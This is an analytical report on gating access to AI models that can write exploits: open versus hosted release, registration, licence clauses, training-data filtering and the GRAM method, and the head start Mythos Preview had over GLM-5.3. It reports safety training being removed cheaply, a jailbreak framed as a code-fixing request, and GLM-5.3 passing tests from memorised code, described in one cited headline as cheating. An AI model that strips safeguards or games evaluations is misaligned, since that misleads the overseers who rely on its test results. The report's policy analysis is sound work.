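# Gating access to dual-use AI capabilities: release, registration and deployment

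## What is gated, and at which points can a gate stand?

Gating access to AI means allowing, refusing or attaching conditions to the use of a model's capabilities. It mostly concerns dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protective and harmful ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) notes that deploying a model with such capabilities risks misuse, while withholding it forfeits the benefits. Since the early 2020s, researchers have described many options between open models, which anyone may download, and closed models, which stay with their developers, though people often argue about access as a choice between the two.

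A model that can write working exploits is useful to both attackers and defenders. An exploit is code or input that turns a flaw in a program into something an attacker can use, such as control of the machine. Brokers pay well for exploits. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites press reports that one buyer offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for an iPhone "zero-day", a flaw for which no patch exists yet. Defenders want exploits too, because the people who maintain large programs have more bug reports than time, and a working exploit proves that a particular bug matters. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credited Anthropic's model Mythos Preview with identifying 271 bugs for a single Firefox version, and rated 180 of them as high severity.

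Attackers and defenders don't need quite the same things. Pesoli and colleagues stress that finding a suspected bug, proving it is real and building a reliable chain of exploits against a hardened phone take very different amounts of work. Defenders can usually do without the chain, so there is some room to allow the first two and refuse the third, but not much, because each is a step towards the next.

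### The model and the way to it

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, retrain it and share it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that programs use to exchange requests and answers.

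Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, based an approach to safety on this difference. Weights are information that people can inspect and copy, but on the right computer they are also a tool. A provider can let people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the information. Shevlane called this controlled interaction structured access. It has two purposes: to prevent users from doing harm with the system, and to prevent them from modifying or rebuilding it to escape those limits. He preferred hosting to handing out copies because of the second purpose.

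Shevlane thought a developer could not share only the harmless part of the information, because a user with how-to knowledge has either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a working version.

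Safeguards also depend on whether the provider keeps the weights or releases them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the safeguards on closed models as a mixture of training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of usage rules. The provider can run classifiers and enforce account bans on its own server. Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can train them out. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

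A model seldom hunts for bugs on its own. It usually runs inside a harness, which is code that gives it files, runs tools for it and checks the results. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks on which the same model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. They conclude that restricting the model is necessary but not enough, because part of the capability lies in code that nobody restricts.

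A gate might also restrict individual abilities rather than a whole model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes how to train one model that a provider can serve with or without certain abilities, including virology and cybersecurity. The largest model it tested had 5 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the models that people worry about.

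### Degrees of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the release options along a line, using systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. The line has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer releases training data and code as well as the weights. She separated hosted from API access because an API lets outsiders do more research, and sometimes retrain the model remotely, while the provider can still track what they do. Most later writing, like this report, calls both hosted access. At several levels, the developer also chooses whether to give access to the general public or a selected group. Developers can restrict even downloads this way, though Solaiman thought this unreliable as a technical mechanism because approved users can share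 their passwords or the file itself.

In a staged release, the developer opens a system step by step and studies misuse between the steps. OpenAI did this in 2019, releasing four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months. A staged release can fail if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because the small versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and OpenAI kept no control over what people did to the copies. He was asking what users can do with a system once they have it, which the system's place on Solaiman's line only partly shows.

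In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people can use it in practice. By their figures, the graphics processors needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model cost $200,000 or more in early 2025, so relatively few of the people free to download it could run it. Access can also widen without any change in release, for example when an easier interface brings in people with little technical skill, some of whom mean harm.

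An obvious objection to all such schemes is that they leave a company in control of access. Shevlane replied that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules the company applies, and that publishing the weights lets each user do as they like but gives them no say over how everybody else uses the technology. The second reply is right about collective control, but it overlooks users' dependence on the provider. A security firm with its own copy of a model can keep using it if a provider changes its mind. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) accordingly grants that open weights rule out abuse by gatekeepers, though they also give everyone else access.

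### Release, registration, deployment

A gate on access to the exploit-writing model can stand at release, registration or deployment. These gates differ in who makes the decision, what they are deciding on, what they know at the time, and whether they can reverse it.

At release, the developer controls the gate and decides for the model as a whole whether to publish the weights and, if not, whether to give anyone outside access. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected partners only and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The evidence at this stage comes from tests. Riegler and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Such a test measures what a model can do, but it doesn't show who will try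 to use it or the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release would add to what existing models and tools already allow.

Several proposals would tie the release decision more closely to tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends setting concrete, testable safety criteria and not releasing models that cannot meet them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) would make distribution depend on measured competence, keep the attacking agent inside a sealed practice network, and release only defensive agents that it has helped to train. This caution is reasonable because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall copies of published ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recommends partial access before full release, which provides some evidence about real users while there is still time to act on it.

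Registration means entry in a list. Its keeper could be a public agency, a standards body or a private platform, and the decision is who or what must appear there (a developer, a model, an agent, a user) and under which name. In the scheme of Toh and Jain, people who want the stronger research models may have to register and prove their identity, so that somebody identifiable answers for the use. An independent body would sort the models themselves into three tiers by capability, autonomy, domain, and declared use and safety, and a model would take the highest tier that any one of these indicates:

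T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Labeling an exploit-writing tool as a teaching aid would therefore not lower its tier. Toh and Jain do not test this, and they describe the curves in their framework as illustrative.

The evidence at registration is often just what the applicant declares, and its value depends on how much of it the registry's keeper checks. If someone retrains a registered model, the entry still names the original, and the original's test results do not carry over to the new version. Removing an entry is easy, but it has an effect only if someone checks the registry before dealing with the model or its user. A copy on a private machine will still run. An entry also need not mean approval. Internet protocol registries, for instance, assign numbers so that computers use the same number for the same thing.

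At deployment, the gatekeeper is the provider that hosts the model, sometimes together with a company that has built an application on it. They decide whether to allow a particular user, and often a single request. They have more evidence than gatekeepers at any other point, including the account, the wording of the request, earlier requests and, in verified-user programmes, some proof of identity or employer. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3, it sorted uses into those that were generally safe, those that were forbidden and those it would judge case by case. It also monitored how customers used the model and could cut off their access.

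Hosted access is also easy to withdraw. In June 2026, after a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company switched both models off for every customer. It restored access about three weeks later. However, a provider cannot withdraw output that a user already has, such as an exploit the model wrote. A provider can also gate the use of a model only while no outsider has the weights, so all of this control depends on the decision at release.

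### The two errors

A gate can fail by admitting a misuser or by refusing a legitimate user. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls these errors under-refusal and over-refusal and traces both to the same cause. The harm from many ambiguous requests depends on who is asking and why, but the text of a request either omits this or includes claims that anyone could make up. As Anthropic understood it, for example, the June directive was triggered by a jailbreak (a way of getting round safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, much as an honest maintainer would.

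At release, publishing a model's weights gives access to all would-be misusers and legitimate users who have the hardware, while withholding the model denies access to everyone in both groups. Better tests of the model can help a developer choose between these two outcomes, but they can't create a third, because the release decision treats all users alike. A gate at deployment can use evidence about particular people, so it can admit some members of each group and refuse others.

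Suppose 10,000 people apply to use the exploit writer and 10 of them mean harm. If the provider's check refuses 5% of the honest applicants and admits 10% of the malicious ones, one malicious applicant gets in and about 500 honest people are refused, making up some 98% of all refusals. A stricter check based on the same evidence would admit fewer malicious applicants but refuse more honest ones. To reduce both errors, the provider has to learn more about the applicants, which reduces their privacy.

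Wybitul points out that if a provider asks for credentials only where the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, since they can still accept the refusal as before. But misusers can also assemble a forbidden answer from innocent-looking questions. To stop that, the provider must ask for credentials on questions the model now answers for everyone, which burdens honest users. He estimates that checking every question about pathogen biology would affect only 0.85% of queries. That estimate probably doesn't transfer to exploits, because finding and fixing bugs is everyday work for programmers, and an equally crude check on it would affect far more queries.

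Wrongly admitting a misuser also does more harm at some gates than at others. On a hosted service, the provider can close the misuser's account, but a misuser who gets a file from a restricted download can send it to others, so a single mistake can bring *a* close to 1 for the whole world. Registration alone probably changes *a* very little, because a misuser can declare a false purpose, yet it shuts out people who cannot or will not give their names. It is useful mostly after a harm has occurred, when somebody needs to trace the source.

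People who are refused access can also look for it elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. If a misuser is refused by a hosted model and downloads another one, the refusal counts as a success in the provider's figures, even though the misuser may go on to attack the same targets. The value of the refusal then depends on how much weaker the downloaded model is.

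## What can a developer still decide at release?

How much a released model helps a misuser depends on what that person could already get elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for release decisions based on this idea. The analyst first names a specific threat, then describes how serious it is without open models and which defences already exist. The analyst then presents evidence of the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models would add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to tell how large the marginal risk was.

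The marginal risk test keeps people from blaming a model for what a search engine or an ordinary hacking tool already provides. It works less well when releases come quickly, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose five developers publish models in turn, each slightly better at writing exploits than the last. All five can honestly report a small marginal risk, yet an attacker ends up with a much better tool than at the start. Comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date would show the total increase, though developers would have to agree on the date.

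A developer that expects a real marginal risk can withhold the model, host it, release it in stages, publish it under a restrictive licence, or remove the dangerous capability before release. These options differ greatly in how much control the developer keeps over the model afterwards.

### Keeping the weights

A developer that withholds a model can still choose any release option later. In the meantime, defenders go without the tool, and the developer cannot control whether a competitor publishes something similar.

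A developer that hosts its model keeps control of everything except the output users already have. This matters because, as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* points out, refusals and filters restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying ability intact. Anyone who finds a new way around them can use that ability. The developer can then fix the flaw for all users of a hosted service at once, but someone with a downloaded copy can decline the fix.

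### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company, tried a staged release in the summer of 2026. In June it had published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model almost without conditions. On 14 August it announced the successor, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model highly capable at finding and exploiting security flaws.

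Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, in which a developer trains a model further on particular kinds of task after it has learned from a large body of general text. As Z.ai scaled up post-training, cyber capability grew "faster than we expected". By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than other open models at finding flaws but far better at exploiting them. Most of the marginal risk therefore lay in exploitation, which defenders need to do less often than finding flaws.

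The two-week delay applied only to the weights. GLM-5.3 was available from the start through Z.ai's API, coding subscription and coding app (SemiAnalysis, 2026). During those two weeks, Z.ai therefore had all the powers of an ordinary hosting provider.

According to Ding and Anderson in *Business Standard* (November 2026), Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before it published the weights. Such warnings are probably the most durable thing a developer can do during a delay, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whichever model an attacker uses, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can train out a refusal. Two weeks gives maintainers very little time, however. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a vendor 90 days before it publishes the details, and volunteers with a backlog can easily need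 longer.

Z.ai also weakened the delay as a gate by fixing its end in advance. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by an Italian technology company, quotes the announcement's promise to release the weights "in two weeks after launch". A stage in a staged release is useful because the developer can look at the evidence and decide not to go on. If the developer promises a date before the tests are finished, it can stop after a bad result only by breaking that promise in front of competitors and waiting customers. Z.ai might have done so. The weights appeared on time or slightly early. noze's later article on the licence, *GLM-5.3*, dates the release to 25 August, though other accounts say 28 August.

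After publication, Z.ai had very little control left. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of security exploits. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, lets publishers require people to request access before downloading. The repository's metadata for *GLM-5.3* show that Z.ai left this setting off, so nobody had to give a name or accept an account check. noze had counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September, and later counts on Hugging Face exceeded 400,000. These figures don't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may download the same file many times. The model has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.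 At one byte each, they fill some 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. But the model card also links to 37 quantisations, versions that store each number less precisely to save space, and noze thinks these bring the model within reach of a laboratory's hardware.

Z.ai had already given up some control before August, because GLM-5.2's weights had been on Hugging Face since June and GLM-5.3 is the same base model with more post-training. Another team with enough computing power and skill could have trained the June weights towards similar abilities without permission. It would have needed Z.ai's training tasks or good substitutes, which are expensive to make. A small criminal group was therefore unlikely to take this route, but the June release had reduced the work required of a well-funded one.

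### What a licence can reach

Z.ai attached one new condition to the weights, which Brand and Lambert (2026) quote in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. It applies to licensees that run a "Model as a Service" business, or have an affiliate that does, if the group's total revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. Z.ai determines the scope and method of the review, and the only stated limit is that it must do so "reasonably".

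According to noze, the rest of the licence follows the MIT text almost word for word. The licence defines Model as a Service as giving third parties access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning (training it further), with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes building the model into specific features of a product for end users, and merely relaying requests to a model that somebody else hosts.

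A licence grants permission on conditions, and the licensor can sue, or threaten to sue, a company that breaks them. That threat is serious for a large cloud provider, which advertises its models publicly and has money to lose. Z.ai can check such a provider's catalogue for GLM-5.3. It has no comparable way to discover that someone is running a copy on rented servers to break into hospitals. That person is already risking prison, so a lawsuit over the licence would not deter them. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers model weights at all, so even large companies have some grounds to contest a claim.

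Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* cites this as an example of how little a prohibition may achieve, and therefore treats technical access to the weights as a more pressing concern than the legal terms.

Z.ai's clause doesn't prohibit any kind of use, so it avoids that problem. It focuses on big hosting companies, and there is a reasonable safety argument for this. A hosting company can screen requests and ban accounts, and the largest ones serve a great many people. If Z.ai's review made them keep good filters, many users who never download the weights would face a gate at deployment. But misusers who want a permissive host will look for one below the threshold, which has no duty under the clause even if it removes the model's refusals and advertises the result to hackers.

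The relaying exemption may also let a very large company sell access without a review. Microsoft offers the model to its cloud customers through a catalogue entry, *FW-GLM-5.3*, which lists Fireworks, a much smaller hosting business, as the publisher. The model runs on Fireworks' infrastructure. Microsoft's revenue is many times the threshold, but if the company only passes requests on to Fireworks, the plain wording seems to exempt it, and Fireworks is too small for the clause to apply. A court or Z.ai might read the arrangement differently, especially as the English text doesn't define "affiliates". Brand and Lambert note that Chinese law defines the corresponding Chinese term, and they expect the uncertainty to deter some companies.

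The clause may be as much about business as about security. Brand and Lambert describe two similar licences from Chinese developers in 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires commercial agreements from companies that sell inference or fine-tuning, while MiniMax M3 requires them above a revenue threshold and also lists prohibited uses. All three licences give the developer leverage over companies that could undercut its own hosted service. Google and Meta instead moved to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the large one.

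### Publishing a model that knows less

None of the options so far restrains an anonymous person who has the weights. Removing the ability before publication might, because every copy would then lack it. A developer can try to do this before, during or after pretraining, the main round of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text.

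The most direct method is to filter out training documents that teach the unwanted skill. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this for open-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or retrieved by a search tool.

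The developers of Evo 2 (2025), an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. This filter was unusually easy to build because databases label viral genomes by host. But the genomes are still public, so someone with the weights can train the model on them. It is difficult even to filter out the text that would help a model write exploits. A bug report that shows where a program breaks is useful to both attackers and maintainers, and a filter that caught all such text would also make the model worse at programming.

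Filtering is expensive if a developer wants more than one version of a model, such as one with virology for virologists and one with cybersecurity for security firms, because it has to train each one separately. Unlearning avoids this by changing a finished model's weights to make it worse at a chosen subject. In one such method, MaxEnt, the developer trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when it reads text on the forbidden subject. The model then appears ignorant of the subject, but most of the knowledge seems to remain in the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* used MaxEnt as a comparison and found that a small amount of further training mostly reversed it.

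That paper's own method, from July 2026, is gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It tries to collect each dangerous subject in a separate part of the network during pretraining, so that the developer can cut the part out later. Most large language models consist of many layers, and each layer contains a block called an MLP, which transforms the signal passing through and holds a large share of the weights. GRAM places several small blocks beside this main one, with one small block, or module, for each dangerous subject. The output of the combined layer is

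h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the incoming signal, E₁ is the main block and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if the block is on and 0 if it is off. The main block always stays on.

The model trains on batches of text labelled by subject. When a batch is on virology, the main block and the virology module are both on. Training always adjusts the module, but it adjusts the shared weights in the rest of the network only with a probability that the developer sets (one half in the main experiment). The module therefore absorbs much of what is specific to virology. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but puts more of the subject into the shared weights.

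When a batch is on general subjects, training adjusts all the shared weights and sometimes (with probability one fifth in that experiment) also switches on one module at random. This trains the network to work with or without the modules. The developer can later remove virology by setting the virology module's m to 0 or deleting its weights from the file.

To measure success, the experiments compare each model with an ordinary one that has trained on all the data. The model's compute ratio on a subject is

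CR = s(model) / s(ordinary model)

where s is the number of training steps that the ordinary model's learning curve needs to reach a given quality of prediction. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on the subject about as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through its training. Perfect removal would give 0, and a subject the developer wants to keep should score 1 or more.

The first trial used a 26-million-parameter model and two million synthetic children's stories, with four of the 48 topics standing in for dangerous knowledge. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for filtering. When stories about alien encounters were kept and stories about deadlines were removed, GRAM scored 0.61 on the deadline stories and filtering scored 0.65. Both scores are well above 0, even though the filtered model was trained on no deadline stories. It had learned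 English and the general shape of a story from the other topics, which was enough to predict much of the text.

The main experiment, which was more realistic, trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on both the kept and the removed subjects, and it needed one training run instead of five. LoRA, an alternative that takes less compute, also came close. It trains a general model first and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject. But LoRA generally got worse when several of these additions were switched on together, while GRAM did not. A provider can switch GRAM's four modules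 on or off in any combination, so one model can serve 16 different sets of abilities.

GRAM had a larger advantage when the labels were incomplete. In one test, only half the training data had labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the rest as general text, so the shared weights learned the dangerous subjects from it. Both methods scored 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to remove, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM keeps every module on when training on unlabelled text, and it probably did better because a module already specialised in virology learned most of what the unlabelled virology papers taught. No developer can label trillions of tokens accurately, so this may be the most useful result in the paper.

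It is less certain how well removal survives an attack. The attack in these experiments was further training on 512 passages from the removed subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted it roughly as well as filtering did and much better than MaxEnt. But O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 600 times as much text, and the GRAM paper predicts that a stronger attack would recover part of the ability, even from filtered models.

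The experimenters also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that removal became more thorough and harder to undo as the models grew. The experiment's design accounts for part of the increased difficulty of undoing removal, because the attack stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

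GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew during post-training, and nobody knows yet whether GRAM's separation survives that stage. Even if Z.ai had kept every cybersecurity paper out of pretraining, long training on programming tasks might have built some of the skill into the shared weights. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, which usually goes along with ability but doesn't directly show whether a model can break into computer systems.

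If the method holds up, a developer could publish the model without its cybersecurity module and host the complete version for verified users. The developer would have to guard the module carefully, because switching it back on restores the model's original cybersecurity ability. Honest people outside the verified group would lose that ability completely, including maintainers who downloaded the model because they could not get verified.

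### The case for openness and the shift in China

*Beyond the Binary* sets out the benefits of open weights before it argues for limits. Anyone can study an open model, adapt it and build on it, and this seems to have spread AI development more widely. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, along with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. By one estimate, open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU, and by another, open-source software contributes about 2.2% of national GDPs in the long run. Neither estimate measures open-weight models, so they mainly show that openness has had economic benefits in related fields.

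*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should open a model in tiers, as evidence accumulates that they can manage the risks, instead of waiting for proof of harm. It favours staging because nobody can recall published weights. Well-meaning users also sometimes weaken safeguards when they adapt a model, and standard tests often miss the change. The paper reported in 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had occurred. That may still be true, but Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike described hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

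Open release has real benefits and can't be undone, but these two facts don't conflict much for ordinary models. For a model that writes working exploits, staged release seems the better default, since a mistaken delay only postpones use by some months. However, one developer can't stage a release on behalf of the others. *Beyond the Binary* observes that a company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The careful company then loses users without hindering misuse.

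It therefore matters that several Chinese developers, who had been among the main publishers of strong open models, changed course within a few months. In September, Brand and Lambert were surprised that Alibaba had begun to publish even its largest Qwen models. By November, according to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba had presented its newest flagship Qwen without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where they could do real harm.

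These companies may have been worried about misuse, their government, or both. The changes came shortly after China's commerce ministry proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of serious attacks, and a developer that expects such a ban has reason to publish something weaker. If the proposed ban was the main reason, the companies could change their practice again when the rules change.

If Tencent and Moonshot made the cuts by filtering training data, their published models would have some protection against people who try to train the abilities back in, but refusals or unlearning would give them very little. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk. The cuts also don't affect earlier releases,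 so a misuser who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too limited can still run GLM-5.3.

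## How long does withholding a model hold back its capability?

By restricting Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic could give its chosen partners at most a head start, meaning the time between restricted access to a capability and its general availability from any source. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on about 28 August, 143 days (roughly 4.7 months) later. The head start is 129 days if it is counted only to 14 August, when Z.ai opened its hosted version.

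These figures measure the head start only if GLM-5.3 can do what Mythos Preview could do in April. The evidence for that is mixed.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, presents Anthropic's own comparison. One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to The Decoder, the benchmark scores a model's progress through five tiers. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target machine.

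*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That gap is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least six in about half of such comparisons, even if every attempt were independent. These attempts probably weren't independent, because 410 attempts at 41 flaws is about ten per flaw.

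The other test used 100 tasks randomly selected from Anthropic's internal collection. The model had to hijack a program's control flow, which means deciding which instructions the program runs next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In a sample of 100, the difference between 4% and 6% is two tasks. The zeros are also weak evidence that those models lack the ability, since a model able to do 3% of such tasks would still fail all 100 about one time in 20.

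Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells only closed models and has called for regulation, so it gains from a finding that an open-weight model is dangerous. It gains less from a finding that a free, downloadable model is nearly as good as Mythos Preview. Its interests are therefore mixed, but it chose and ran the tests, and GLM-5.3 looks weaker in other people's results.

Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, give GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, 78.0%. Mythos Preview scored 74.2% in an OpenAI table that the security company Penligent relays in *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. By these numbers, GLM-5.3 was still about 20 points behind Mythos Preview, the April model. However, the percentages probably include credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted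 only complete exploits. Two models that complete the same number of exploits can therefore score differently if one gets much further on the rest. The companies also ran the tests with their own harnesses, so a comparison across their tables is rough at best.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. It completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. This measure is generous because it ignores how often the model failed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that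 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. So GLM-5.3 may lag further behind in running a whole attack than in writing an exploit.

Irregular also found that models can pass many tests of this kind partly by using memorised code. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a memorised copy of the code. Closed models did this too. A model that has memorised the original can detect what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were always there. Anthropic's hands-on sessions are better evidence of whether a model can find such flaws, because the researchers were looking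 for ones that nobody had reported. Kumari describes one session in which GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at producing finished exploits, and probably fell short of it elsewhere. A fair estimate of the head start in exploit writing is 4.7 months, but the head start in long attacks on networks may have continued past August.

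The answer also depends on whether a hosted model with safeguards counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was already on general sale when GLM-5.3 appeared, and it scored 73.5% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's table, almost the same as Mythos Preview. But OpenAI hosts that model and can screen requests. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's test, and Fasano and colleagues found that users could largely remove its safeguards. For misuse, the August date therefore matters more than the date a comparable hosted model arrived.

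### Other estimates of the lag

The gap between one pair of models could be a fluke, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, have measured it for other pairs. The usual method is to find an older closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and count the months between the two releases.

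In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Leading open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that the 4-to-7-month range comes from two kinds of test: 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading US systems.

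| Tester and measure | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| CAISI, several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | leading closed models | 8 |
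| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | leading US systems | 4 |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4.7 |

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a shorter lag in general capability. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months on its index, which combines many benchmarks.

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different abilities. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on short cyber tasks than on a 32-step network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found the model strongest on small, well-defined tasks. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer scenarios, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or just lost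 track of a long plan. General benchmarks include subjects that a developer may have paid less attention to, so they can be a poor guide to the head start in cybersecurity.

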